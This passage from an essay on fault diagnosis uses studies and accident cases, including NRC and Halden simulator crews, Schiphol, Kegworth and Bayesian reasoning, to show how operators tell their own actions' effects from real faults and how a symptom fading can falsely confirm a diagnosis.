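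But the stories differ from an operator's situation in two ways. A finished dish could win only if it also impressed the judges, so winning required both the visible and the hidden event, and choosing one did not mean rejecting the other. The stories also listed every possible cause and how common it was. Hagmayer and Waldmann likewise told their students that the second ship existed. An operator may never have heard of the fault, and Bayes' rule cannot correct for that, because a cause with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

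### Which readings people use

The calculation assumes that an operator who starts to suspect a fault will use all the evidence. Shreeves, Gugerty and Moore (2020), in *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, tested this in three studies with 279 students. The students saw a diagram of 25 to 35 water tanks connected by pipes. Clean water flowed in at one side, but one tank was rusty, so rusty water came out of at least one pipe on the other side. The students' task was to find the rusty tank while spending as little imaginary money as possible. Testing a pipe cost $10, and inspecting a tank cost $80.

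Most students started from the rusty water and traced it upstream, testing pipes along the way. This method, called backtracking, eventually finds the fault but makes no use of the outlets with clean water. Another method, called elimination, uses them to rule out tanks. A rusty tank would have contaminated everything downstream of it, so any tank that leads to a clean outlet can't be the source.

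In each study, only 18% of the students used elimination consistently, while 55% to 67% relied on backtracking and the rest fell in between. The students who used elimination needed fewer than two pipe tests per problem, while those who relied on backtracking needed five or six. But the elimination users thought for about 27 to 41 seconds before each test, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for the backtrackers. Over a whole problem, elimination took about as long as the more common form of backtracking. A simpler form, in which students just tested the next pipe upstream, was the quickest, so it would be the sensible choice where tests are easy to run and time is short.

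Students who scored higher on reasoning tests used elimination more. Only the second study combined two measures of open-mindedness and intellectual engagement, and students who scored low on these relied more on the simplest form of backtracking. These correlations do not show that training in open-mindedness would improve diagnosis.

The students had no action of their own to blame, and they knew there was exactly one fault. The study shows that many people neglect normal readings once they are looking for a fault, even though a normal reading can be the symptom that distinguishes one fault from another. It can't show whether people notice that something is broken, since the students already knew.

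People also simplify when they reason about quantities that vary continuously, as most control-room readings do. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, most participants judged the variables two at a time and often inferred a direct link between two that were connected only through a third. An operator who compares only the outflow with the level would be doing the same thing and would miss the inflow.

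### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach* (2010), describes a sensor fault whose main effect looked like the response the pilots wanted from the aircraft.

The sensor was a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. The aircraft had two, and the autothrottle used the left one. At about 1,950 feet on the approach, the left altimeter's reading jumped to −8 feet. The altimeter passed this on as a valid measurement, so no failure warning appeared. Because the reading put the aircraft at ground level and it was set up for landing, the autothrottle switched to the mode it uses just before touchdown and pulled both thrust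 levers back to idle.

The pilots had reason to expect idle thrust. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway so late that they met the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, from above. They had to lose height and speed together, which takes very little thrust, so a working autothrottle would also have moved the thrust levers to idle.

Idle thrust was almost certain with or without the fault, so the ratio in the earlier calculation was close to 1, and seeing idle thrust gave the pilots almost no reason to raise their estimate of a fault. The Safety Board says that the steep approach masked the autothrottle's change of mode. At Schiphol, the autothrottle wrongly switched to a mode that set idle thrust when the approach required idle thrust anyway, whereas in the Sriwijaya accident the automation hid the fault by compensating for it.

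Idle thrust stopped being correct at about 750 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 144 knots, the speed the crew had selected. A healthy autothrottle would then have added power to hold that speed. Instead, the levers stayed at idle and the speed kept falling, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide slope. The levers and engine readings had not changed, but idle thrust was now evidence of a fault because a healthy system would have chosen more thrust.

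The pilots therefore had to notice that something they had already seen now meant something different. They also had other cues. The border of the airspeed display began to flash at 126 knots, and the displays showed the nose unusually high and the autothrottle in "RETARD" mode. But the crew were still working through the landing checklist, and nobody reacted until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, went off at about 460 feet.

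The first officer then pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The altimeter fault was partly visible. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the false height had set off landing gear warnings earlier in the approach, which the captain correctly blamed on the radio altimeter. But the manuals did not make it clear that the same reading could close the thrust levers, and the pilots did not connect the faulty altimeter to the levers closing.

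The flight recorder covered eight flights and showed that the same thing had happened on two earlier ones. The starting probability of an altimeter fault on this aircraft was therefore far above 1%, but a crew who had not flown those flights could not know this unless someone told them.

It was reasonable to attribute the idle thrust to the descent while the aircraft needed to slow down. The crew failed later, when they did not notice the speed falling. It is impossible to know whether they ever considered why the levers were at idle, and they may have had no explanation because the lever position had not yet seemed to need one.

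### "What changed recently?"

Engineers who run large websites have made it a working rule to suspect recent actions first. John Allspaw's master's thesis at Lund University, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), follows a team of engineers through an outage at an online marketplace during a busy shopping period. The engineers began by looking for a recent software change that matched the trouble. When they found none, they considered anything they could think of. They tended to pick the explanation that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled those of a recent outage or of an old one that had been hard to solve.

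Engineers have good reason to suspect the latest change first. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. Software that worked yesterday and has not changed will probably work today, unless its surroundings have changed. Companies also keep a log of changes, so an engineer can review the latest ones in minutes and can often undo a suspect change before understanding what was wrong with it. When an outage is costing money, it makes sense to start with a quick test of the most likely cause, even if that cause fairly often turns out to be the wrong one.

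But the 70% refers to changes in general, so it does not show that the latest change caused a particular outage. If a company releases a change every half hour, day and night, every outage will begin within half an hour of a change, whatever its cause. The engineers therefore cannot rely on timing alone and have to ask what the change did and whether it could have affected the part that is failing. If a system changes only once a month and an outage starts ten minutes after a change, the timing is strong evidence that the change caused it.

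Engineers who follow the rule can also find a real cause and leave the more important one in place. A new feature that slightly increases the load on a database may bring it down only because a backup server failed unnoticed a week earlier. Removing the feature will restore the service, and the recovery may persuade the engineers that they have found the whole problem.

Other causes never appear in the log, because nobody on the team changed anything. A disk fills up, a supplier changes its own software, or customers start using the site in a new way. A security certificate, which lets browsers confirm that they have reached the right site, expires on a date fixed months in advance. The latest entry in the log will then be an unrelated change, made perhaps a few minutes before.

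## Simulator crews who had to tell their own actions from a fault

Accident investigators mostly see the explanations that turned out wrong. To find out how often operators are right to blame their own actions, researchers have to put several crews through the same emergency and record what each one concludes. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis did this for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), the study mentioned earlier in which two crews attributed the effects of a leaking valve to their own cooldown.

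Nuclear operators have to follow written emergency procedures step by step, and the researchers wanted to know whether crews still need to work out for themselves what is wrong. They ran two kinds of emergency, a loss of cooling and a pipe leak, on the training simulators of two plants with pressurized water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. Eleven crews of four or five people took part at each plant during their regular retraining. Half of the 22 crews were working shifts at the time, and the other half were office staff who keep up their operating licences. The researchers analysed 38 runs in all.

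The researchers worked mainly from videotapes. They assumed that nobody in a crew had noticed a reading if nobody mentioned it during the run or in the debriefing. A quiet crew could therefore seem less observant than it was.

### A cooldown and a leak at the same time

The reactor's heat boils water in steam generators, and pumps have to keep replacing that water. In the loss-of-cooling scenarios, called "loss of heat sink", all the usual feedwater pumps failed. Under the procedure, the crews had to use another set of pumps, which deliver water at a lower pressure. Before these could work, the crew had to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit to below 1,920 pounds per square inch (psi), block the signals that would start safety injection automatically, and then release steam from at least one steam generator until its pressure was down to about 550 psi.

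The researchers had disabled the spray that could have lowered the circuit's pressure, so the crews had to open the relief valve on top of the pressurizer. The valve still leaked after they closed it, although its indicator showed it as closed.

From then on, two things were lowering the level and pressure in the pressurizer. Releasing steam cools the steam generators, which then draw more heat from the reactor's cooling water. That water contracts as it cools, so the pressurizer's level and pressure fall. A leaking relief valve also makes them fall. The crews knew about the cooldown because they were causing it, but nothing in the procedures mentioned a leak. They had also just blocked the automatic system that would have responded to the falling pressure.

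If the leak continues, water eventually boils in the reactor vessel, and the pressurizer level rises while the pressure keeps falling, as happened at Three Mile Island. A cooldown alone lowers both, so a rising level with falling pressure distinguished a leak from a cooldown.

Another clue was in the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge. The crews expected some activity there because they had opened the valve themselves. But the tank kept filling after they had closed the valve, and it burst if the leak went on long enough. A crew only had to close the block valve on the same line to stop the leak.

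### The first plant

Ten crews ran the scenario at the first plant. The researchers excluded two that had accidentally set off safety injection while lowering the pressure. Of the other eight, five commented on the pressurizer while its level and pressure were still dropping, and three of these explicitly attributed the drop to the cooldown. This was reasonable, because the crews were releasing steam and had reason to expect a drop.

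Five of the eight crews eventually found the leak. Blaming the cooldown early does not seem to have prevented crews from finding it. Of the five crews that commented early, three blamed the cooldown. Only two of the five failed to find the leak, so at least one of those three must have revised its explanation. Two of the three crews that said nothing until later also found the leak.

All eight crews saw the level rise and noticed a problem with the discharge tank, and seven concluded that a steam bubble had formed in the reactor vessel. The crews that missed the leak did so mostly because they didn't see that one fault could explain all the symptoms. The diagnosis went very differently in three of the crews, which Roth and colleagues identify by letter.

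In crew M, the reactor operator reported that the pressurizer level was "screaming" upwards, and within seconds the shift supervisor suggested a leak. Over the next few minutes, the crew reasoned that a leak with these effects had to be at the top of the pressurizer, where the steam is. The supervisor asked about the relief valve. The reactor operator doubted it could be leaking much, but another crew member proposed closing the block valve to see what happened. About five minutes after the operator's first report, the pressure in the discharge tank had stopped rising. The tank had not burst, and the pressurizer had not filled.

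Crew E saw the same signs but could not connect them. The reactor operator realised that steam must be forming somewhere in the circuit. The pressurizer filled, and a minute later the discharge tank burst. The supervising operator, who reads out the procedures and directs the crew, asked where the water in the tank was coming from, and nobody knew. Four minutes after the tank burst, the supervising operator wondered aloud about a relief valve, but nobody followed this up. When an alarm showed water collecting in the containment building, the crew considered a failed pump seal instead.

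Crew E did not end up blaming the cooldown. The supervising operator told the others that something in the reactor circuit remained unexplained, but that the core was still being cooled and restoring feedwater mattered more, and they agreed. The infusion team had made a similar choice when it treated the patient's blood pressure without knowing the cause. But Crew E took a greater risk, because working on the feedwater did nothing about the leak and the circuit kept losing water.

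Crew H did settle on a wrong explanation. It thought the level was rising because letdown, a line that normally drains some water from the circuit, was out of service. That could have explained a rising level but not a steam bubble in the reactor vessel. The crew never mentioned such a bubble, and there was no sign that it had checked the water level in the vessel, which fell to 76%. Crew H came closest of the eight crews to fixation. However, no alarm or procedure had prompted it to check the vessel level, and the crews that did check it did so because they already had a suspicion.

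A correct diagnosis did not always lead to the remedy. Four of the five crews that found the leak closed the block valve. In crew A, the supervising operator decided not to close it because he or she feared it might not open again if needed. In some runs the instructors kept the leak going after the crew had closed the block valve, because the researchers wanted to see whether the crew would start safety injection by hand. A caution in the procedure allowed crews to start it if conditions "degrade", but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they had thought they must wait for a more specific criterion.

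Roth and colleagues estimate that about one crew in ten had difficulty across the whole study, or roughly one crew in each scenario. Three of the eight crews never found this leak, so that figure understates how hard it was to find. With only eight crews, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Two of the crews included a training instructor who knew the scenario but had orders not to offer opinions. Only one of these two crews found the leak.

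### The second plant

The scenario at the second plant began much the same way, but closing the block valve always stopped the leak, and the crews eventually got feedwater back. They then returned to an ordinary shutdown procedure, which required them to start safety injection if the pressure or level was too low.

Three of the ten crews closed the block valve when they closed the relief valve, before they had any reason to suspect a leak. They may have done so from habit, since this plant normally keeps the block valve closed at low pressure. Another five crews closed the block valve because they suspected the leak, three of them because the pressure was falling fast and two because of the discharge tank. The other two, crews 5 and 11, never suspected the relief valve.

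Crew 2, one of the five, started with the wrong explanation. The reactor operator attributed the falling level to the cooldown, and the shift supervisor agreed. The crew started a pump to add water, so it had to allow for the pump's effect on the level too. About four minutes after the operator first remarked on the falling pressure, a high-level alarm went off for the discharge tank. The operator closed the block valve within seconds, and the crew decided that the leak had caused part of the fall. Because the cooldown was real, the crew only had to accept a second cause, which the students in Hagmayer and Waldmann's pirate game were slow to do.

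The eight crews that had closed the block valve had no leak during the cooldown, yet their level and pressure also fell a long way. The first plant could not provide this comparison. Seven of the ten crews were worried enough to consider starting safety injection by hand, but all seven at first decided against it and blamed the cooldown for the drops. Six of them had no leak at that point and were right, but the seventh, crew 11, had a leaking relief valve.

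Five of these seven crews, including crew 11, had already returned to the shutdown procedure when they first considered injection. The table shows how many crews were in each position. Its rows overlap because a crew could meet more than one criterion.

| Situation | Crews with no leak | Crews with a leak | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First considered safety injection | 6 | 1 | All held off |
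| Pressure below 1,830 psi at a step that called for injection | 5 | 2 | All held off |
| Pressurizer level below 4% | 5 | 0 | One started injection, three held off, one did not consider it |
| Cooling water too close to boiling | 0 | 2 | One started injection, one had not reacted when the run ended |

All seven crews that reached the step had low pressure, so pressure could not distinguish the crews with a leak from those without one. The low-level criterion for safety injection was misleading because the five crews without a leak met it, while for the two crews with a leak, steam in the reactor vessel had already pushed the level back up. Only the last criterion, subcooling, separated the two groups. Subcooling is how far the water is below its boiling point.

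Crew 11 and the six other crews that held off at first reasoned in the same way from similar readings. The other six were right to blame their own actions, but an investigator who saw only crew 11 might conclude that operators are too ready to do so. Assuming a leak every time would not have been safer, because starting safety injection would have cut off the feedwater that the crews had just recovered, or at least delayed the recovery. Crew 8 had no leak but started safety injection when the level fell below 4%.

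Such explanations would be right at a different rate from six out of seven in a working plant, because the researchers built a leaking valve into every run. The leak was harmless in some runs only because the crews had closed the block valve. Relief valves presumably leak much less often in working plants, so an operator who blames a real cooldown for a modest fall in level should be right more often than these crews were. As in the earlier probability example, the first explanation is reasonable, but it is still not safe to stop looking.

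Some crews blamed the cooldown but still looked for evidence that they were wrong. In crew 7, the shift technical advisor argued that the fall in level was "operator induced" and that the crew should check its other instruments before deciding. The supervising operator agreed to wait but asked to be told if the crew could not maintain the level, in which case they would start the injection. The level then recovered to about 6%. Crew 10 checked the pump seals, the pressure and radiation in the containment building, and the level in the reactor vessel, and found no sign of a leak.

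Crew 11 held to the cooldown explanation for a long time and decided against safety injection because of it. It reversed that decision when the technical advisor noticed that the water was too close to boiling, which met a written criterion. It is unclear whether the crew had changed its mind about the cause by then, since it could follow the criterion without knowing why the water was so close to boiling.

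Crew 5 is a poor example of a team failure because everyone except the supervising operator knew the scenario in advance. The others reported that the level was rising, that the pressure was still falling and that the water was close to boiling, but they deliberately left these facts unconnected. The supervising operator had still not connected them when the run ended. The case shows that one person can receive all the evidence and still miss the leak, but it does not show what an ordinary crew would have done.

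There is a similar doubt about crew 1's success. It was one of the six crews that rightly held off, but partly on the advice of a shift supervisor who already knew the scenario. Excluding crews 1 and 5 leaves eight crews. Three of them closed the valve before suspecting anything, four found the leak and one did not.

Roth and colleagues also had no randomly assigned control group. The crews without a leak were those that had closed the block valve, in five cases because they had worked out what was wrong. These crews may have been better at diagnosis than crews 5 and 11, so their later decisions do not show how a typical crew would judge a cooldown.

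### The pipe-leak scenarios

The other emergency in the study also required crews to recognise the effects of their own actions. Water from the reactor's high-pressure circuit leaked into a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown, and eventually broke a pipe at one plant and a heat exchanger at the other. The crews reached a step where they had to check whether the pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing". The step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, which would lose pressure. But pressure also falls when a crew is cooling the plant, and the crews had learned in training to count such a fall as "stable".

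At the first plant, the pressure was falling for six of the 11 crews when they reached this step, and five of them attributed the fall to their own actions and carried on. At the second plant, it was falling for six of nine crews, and four of them did the same. The steam generators were intact in every run, so all nine crews that carried on were right. A crew that took the question literally had to go back to the beginning of the procedure, which delayed it while the reactor was losing water.

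Crew G considered its own effects on the pressure and looked for independent signs of a fault. The shift supervisor pointed out that the crew was feeding three of the steam generators at the maximum rate. The supervising operator added that safety injection was cooling the reactor circuit and that nothing else suggested a broken steam generator. The crew apparently did not calculate how much these effects should lower the pressure, so it might have missed a small break that made it fall slightly faster.

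Five crews at the second plant compared what they saw with what they expected, and all five realised that they were not dealing with a simple leak before they had any direct evidence of a problem elsewhere. The first alarms suggested an ordinary leak inside the containment building. But the pressurizer was losing water so fast that such a leak should have made the building much more humid and raised its pressure, and the instruments there showed too little change. Only a crew with a fairly definite idea of what should be happening could notice that this symptom was missing.

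A crew's own action could also create a misleading clue. At the second plant, radioactive water was leaking into a separate cooling system with two halves, called trains. The procedure for this problem required the crew to transfer a group of equipment from one train to the other. Radiation alarms then sounded in the second train too, presumably because the contaminated water had moved with the equipment. Three crews concluded from this that the equipment was the source of the leak. One of them, crew 11 again, had previously suspected a part of the low-pressure system, which was much closer to the truth, but abandoned that idea.

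At the first plant, the crews differed most in whether they noticed a single early alarm from the low-pressure system. Five noticed it, and four of those identified the problem in that system early. Of the other six, four learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, telephoned with a report or a strong hint, and one never located it. The sixth, crew J, first suspected a line from the pump seals and closed it. When the pressure kept falling, the crew dropped the idea at once and went through the printed list of alarms, where it found the one it had missed. It had a plausible explanation for the leak a few minutes after closing the wrong line.

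Eight of the 11 crews at the first plant finished with a single explanation that covered all the symptoms. Five had begun with an implausible explanation, and three of them replaced it. Each time, the better idea came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. Roth and colleagues take this as a hint that newcomers to a problem correct mistakes more easily than the people who made them. The result barely supports this, because if each of a crew's four or five members were equally likely to have the better idea, it would come from someone else in all three crews 42% to 51% of the time.

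Sharing information mattered more clearly for crew 3 at the second plant, where one member knew that the discharge tank had burst but never told the supervising operator. The crew noticed the trouble in the low-pressure system only late and by accident, when an operator stopped a pump and a pressure reading did not fall as expected.

### The Halden experiments

Roth and colleagues hid the leak from every crew, so they could not compare crews that had to infer it with crews that could read it off a display. An experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway included both. *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods*, by Dang, Bye and colleagues, describes how researchers there ran 14 crews of three licensed operators through a simulator between October and December 2006. Each crew faced two types of emergency, each in a simple "base" version and a "complex" version with extra faults that masked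 the main problem.

The project's larger purpose was to test human reliability analysis (HRA), the methods engineers use to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task. Teams of analysts who had not seen the crews' results predicted what the crews would find difficult, and the researchers then compared the predictions with the simulator runs. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which summarises the results, reports that organisations from ten countries took part.

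One emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets slightly radioactive water from the reactor circuit into the steam system. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes its two versions. In the base version, radiation alarms sounded almost immediately and pointed to the burst tube. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment as the tube, the reactor shut down automatically and the main steam valves closed. Nobody told the crews that the radiation indications on the steam side had also failed.

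For these crews, the broken pipe was an obvious explanation for the disturbance, and the dead radiation indications seemed to rule out a burst tube. The five crews at Roth and colleagues' second plant had reasoned correctly from the absence of a symptom. That reasoning works only if the instrument that should show the symptom is working, so it would have misled a Halden crew, whose display did not show a symptom that was present.

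Later in the complex version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor circuit, and a relief valve then remained partly open. The indicator showed the valve as open to half the crews and as closed to the other half. The researchers counted a crew as successful if it ordered the block valve closed within five minutes. Every crew that saw "open" succeeded, so these operators clearly knew how to handle a leaking relief valve once the display showed it. The crews that saw "closed" had the harder task of inferring the leak from other readings, much like the crews in the American study.

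The other emergency was a total loss of feedwater. If a crew could not restore the supply, it had to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means pumping water into the reactor circuit and letting it escape through the relief valves. The procedure called for this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12%, even after the steam generators were empty. One of the remaining pumps was running and seemed able to restore the supply, but it was too weak to deliver water in time.

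A crew that followed the procedure literally would have waited forever, because the criterion could never be met. But the steady readings were themselves a sign that the gauges were stuck, since a steam generator that is boiling and receiving no water has to lose level. The operators faced the same difficulty as the pilots at Schiphol, who had to recognise that thrust levers that had not moved were now evidence of a fault.

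The researchers scored this task in two stages. A crew failed the first stage if it did not start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry, and failed the second if it still had not started within the next 25 minutes. No crew failed both stages in ten observed runs of the base version or ten of the complex version, even with two false gauges. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* nevertheless rates the complex version as unambiguously harder, partly because of when crews started bleed and feed compared with when they should have.

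Ten successes out of ten is weak evidence that crews rarely fail. The researchers calculated that a result with no failures fitted failure rates spanning about three orders of magnitude and excluded only rates above roughly one in ten. A failure in these experiments also often meant that a crew was late. In some of the runs counted as failures, the crew later carried out the task and brought the emergency under control.

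Conditions in the simulator also differed from those at work. According to Dang and colleagues, the operators' own plant had conventional control panels, while the Halden simulator used computer screens and modelled a French plant with some different equipment. The crews were trained on the differences beforehand, but they may still have been slower to spot a false reading on an unfamiliar screen. The Halden researchers chose scenarios they expected to be challenging, but operators in a simulator know that something will go wrong.

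A smaller American study with four crews hid a feedwater failure more thoroughly. One pump started automatically and its flow meter correctly showed full flow, but an open valve downstream of the meter was diverting the water before it reached the steam generators. The control room had no indicator for that valve. The plant's computer used the flow reading, so it did not raise its most serious warning about the loss of cooling. The crews had to trust the falling levels in the steam generators over the flow reading.

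If the operators shut the reactor down by hand before it shut down automatically, they had 45 minutes from the shutdown to work this out and start bleed and feed. If they waited for the automatic shutdown, which came within about a minute, they had 13 minutes. A crew that took 20 minutes to realize the flow reading was misleading could therefore succeed or fail because of a decision it had made before that reading appeared.

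## When the symptom fades after the wrong action

The simulator crews had to decide whether their own actions had caused a symptom. When a symptom goes away after operators act, they face the reverse problem of deciding whether the action removed it. They are likely to conclude that it did, and therefore that they were right about the cause.

Suppose a laptop's screen goes dark, and the owner pushes in a cable just as the screen wakes by itself. The owner will probably think the cable was loose. The mistake does no harm, but the owner is unlikely to discover it, because people usually look for another cause only after a remedy fails.

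This kind of false confirmation can be far more dangerous in an aircraft. Besnard and colleagues use the example of an air crash near the English village of Kegworth.

### Kegworth

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast with 126 people on board. The official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) uses the flight recorders and the accounts of the crew, who all survived, to reconstruct what happened next.

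At 28,300 feet, the outer part of a fan blade in the left engine broke off. The aircraft began to shudder and the pilots smelled burning, but no warning light came on and no bell rang. The left engine's fan speed swung between 99% and 74% of its reference value, while the right engine's readings stayed steady.

The commander disconnected the autopilot, took over the flying and asked which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer answered. Nineteen seconds after the shaking started, the commander told the first officer to throttle it back. The crew disconnected the autothrottle and closed the right throttle.

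The shuddering stopped within a second or two. The commander later recalled that the smoke and the smell had also lessened. He ordered the first officer to shut the right engine down, then held off because things seemed to be running well, and radio calls delayed the crew further. They shut it down 2 minutes and 7 seconds after the blade failed. The commander said that the last of the smoke and smell then cleared, which finally convinced him that he had done the right thing.

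The aircraft flew on its damaged engine for more than 16 minutes. At 900 feet, 2.4 nautical miles (4.4 km) from the runway at East Midlands Airport, that engine abruptly lost power. The crew tried to restart the right engine but had less than a minute. The aircraft crashed into an embankment of the M1 motorway, and 47 passengers died.

### Why the left engine settled

A jet engine's compressor uses rows of spinning blades to force air into the combustion chamber. If the air stops flowing smoothly over the blades, the compressor stalls, and hot gas bursts forward through it. The pressure in the chamber then drops, which can let the compressor recover. But if the engine is still receiving more fuel than it can handle, the compressor will stall again. A series of these stalls in the left engine caused the shuddering.

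The broken blade had disturbed the airflow and unbalanced the fan, so the engine could no longer sustain full climb power, though it could still run steadily on slightly less fuel. The autothrottle controlled the fuel by moving the throttle levers to hold each fan at a target speed. When the left fan slowed, the autothrottle normally moved the lever forward. But if the fan fell more than 10% below the target, the autothrottle chose a lower setting until the engine picked up, to avoid overloading an engine that was not responding. So as the fan speed swung up and down, the left lever moved back and forth.

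When the crew disconnected the autothrottle, it happened to have set the left lever slightly lower than a normal climb required. The lever stayed there, and the left engine recovered and settled at 96%. Trimble concludes that the lower setting was the most probable reason for the recovery, which began almost exactly when the crew closed the right throttle.

The pilots were therefore probably right that something they had done had stopped the shuddering, but they had taken two steps within a few seconds and credited the wrong one. If the first officer had said "left", they would presumably still have disconnected the autothrottle, then closed the left throttle, and the shuddering would have stopped then too, so they could learn almost nothing from the improvement about which engine was damaged.

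Luck also played a part, because at another moment the autothrottle might have left the lever at a setting the engine could not sustain. The shuddering would then have continued after the pilots closed the right throttle, giving them a strong reason to reconsider.

It is less certain why the smell cleared. It came from blade tips rubbing against the linings around them, and it reached the cabin and flight deck through the air that the engines supply. Trimble thinks further rubbing was unlikely at the left engine's low speeds during the descent. The commander began to reduce that engine's power about a minute after closing the right throttle, before the crew shut the right engine down. This reduction may explain why the smell cleared when it did.

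### The evidence that remained

Although the shuddering had stopped, the unbalanced fan kept vibrating. Many passengers felt it, but the pilots apparently did not. Each engine had a vibration gauge that read up to 5. The left gauge should have reached 5 within about two seconds of the blade failure, and it stayed there for about three minutes, while the right gauge stayed normal. The gauges therefore indicated a problem in the left engine both when the crew throttled back the right one and when they shut it down.

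Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading. The commander rarely looked at the vibration gauges because he thought them unreliable, as older ones had been. The newer system filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's shafts, but his training had not highlighted the improvement. The pointer was a small light at the edge of the dial, close to a more prominent figure in the same colour, and no warning drew attention to it.

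The commander later said he had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine. On this model, the cabin received air from both engines, and the flight deck had its own supply from the left one. Smoke on the flight deck therefore suggested, if anything, a fault in the left engine. Trimble doubts that the commander had time for this reasoning before acting and thinks he more likely relied on the first officer's answer. After the shutdown, the commander asked the head of the cabin crew whether there had been smoke in the cabin. There had been, but damage to either engine could have caused it.

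Many passengers and three cabin attendants had better evidence, because they had seen flames or sparks coming from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right engine, some of these passengers were puzzled, but none told the crew. The three attendants said afterwards that they had not heard him mention the right engine.

About seven and a half minutes after the blade failed, the commander started to go over the symptoms with the first officer. Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a further descent and a change of radio frequency, and he did not return to the subject. Trimble thinks the commander might have recognised the risk of a mistake with more time. But the vibration reading had fallen by then, and no other instrument clearly indicated damage, so the pilots would have had to rely mostly on memory.

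The symptom came back before the engine failed. Nearly five minutes before the crash, the commander increased the left engine's power to level the aircraft at 3,000 feet, and its vibration gauge returned to 5. Neither pilot mentioned it. The engine delivered the power the commander wanted, and Trimble thinks this must have reassured him again. The pilots still had time then to restart the right engine.

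In June 1989, fan blades broke in the same way on two other Boeing 737-400s, and both crews identified the damaged engine. One crew relied entirely on the vibration gauge, since the commander noticed nothing unusual on the other engine instruments. These cases show that a crew could use the gauge during such a failure, but they are a poor measure of how easily the Kegworth pilots could have done so. By June, the Kegworth accident was widely known, and investigators had recommended that pilots be told about the gauges and about smoke from a damaged fan.

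### A wrong choice and a false confirmation

Making a wrong diagnosis and persisting in it are separate failures. The Kegworth pilots blamed the right-hand engine before any symptom had faded, so the fading cannot explain their initial choice. Trimble attributes the choice mainly to haste. The first officer could not remember what he had seen on the instruments. He may have found them hard to interpret or looked at them during a six-second lull between engine stalls.

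Closing the right throttle did not make the crash inevitable. Trimble says that if the instruments had given no clear answer, it would have been proper to reduce the power of each engine in turn to find the source of the vibration. He thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept stalling after the crew closed the right throttle. The end of the stalling seems to have mattered because it falsely confirmed the crew's diagnosis and ended their search for the fault, although operators also persist in wrong explanations for other reasons.

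It is hard to say how much the false confirmation mattered compared with the pilots' workload and the inconspicuous gauges, which also made a correction less likely. Besnard and colleagues interpret a single accident, using evidence that investigators assembled afterwards. They have no comparison crew that closed the wrong throttle but felt the shaking continue. Kegworth is good evidence that false confirmation can contribute to a disaster, but it cannot show how often false confirmation misleads operators.

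### How much an improvement proves

The value of an improvement as evidence depends on how often it would have happened anyway. Suppose an operator thinks a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the remedy will clear the symptom within a few minutes 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the symptom may still fade, either by itself or because something else has changed. By Bayes' rule:

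odds that the diagnosis is right = 1 × (0.9 ÷ chance of fading if it is wrong)

The first 1 is the even starting odds. The table gives the results and what the operator should believe if the symptom persists.

| Chance that the symptom fades if the diagnosis is wrong | Probability that the diagnosis is right if the symptom fades | Probability that it is right if the symptom persists |
|---|---|---|
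| 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If the symptom rarely fades without the right remedy, an improvement almost confirms the operator's diagnosis. But if the symptom would have faded 60% of the time anyway, an improvement raises the operator's confidence in the diagnosis only from 50% to 60%. A failure to improve would have been much stronger evidence against the diagnosis. The same arithmetic applies whether a pilot, an engineer or an AI agent made the repair.

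Operators can easily underestimate the figure in the first column. They tend to act when a symptom is at its worst, and a fluctuating symptom will usually ease after that whatever they do. They may also change several things at once, as the Kegworth pilots did.

An operator can check whether an action made a symptom fade by looking at records of times when the same symptom appeared and nobody took the action. If the symptom usually cleared within minutes, the operator should give the action little credit. The operator can also undo the action and see whether the symptom comes back. Suppose the operator is 60% confident in the diagnosis after the symptom fades. Suppose also that after the action is undone, the symptom has a 90% chance of returning if the diagnosis is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The operator's confidence should rise to 87% if the symptom returns and drop to 16% if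 it doesn't.

At Kegworth, reversing the action would have meant opening the right throttle again. That engine was healthy and would have run smoothly. But pilots who believe an engine is on fire have good reason to leave it alone, so comparing the two vibration gauges would have been a much safer test.

The aircraft's checklist for smoke from the air conditioning included only a partial comparison. If earlier steps failed, the crew was to switch off the right-hand air-conditioning unit. If the smoke continued, they were to switch it back on and switch off the left one. If the smoke stopped after the first attempt, they were to continue the flight with the right-hand unit off. A crew following the checklist would not have tested the left unit if the smoke had faded by coincidence after they switched off the right one.

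### The Cloudflare outage

During a large internet outage on 18 November 2025, a system repeatedly recovered without anyone repairing it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, explains in its post-mortem how these recoveries helped to mislead its engineers (Cloudflare, 2025).

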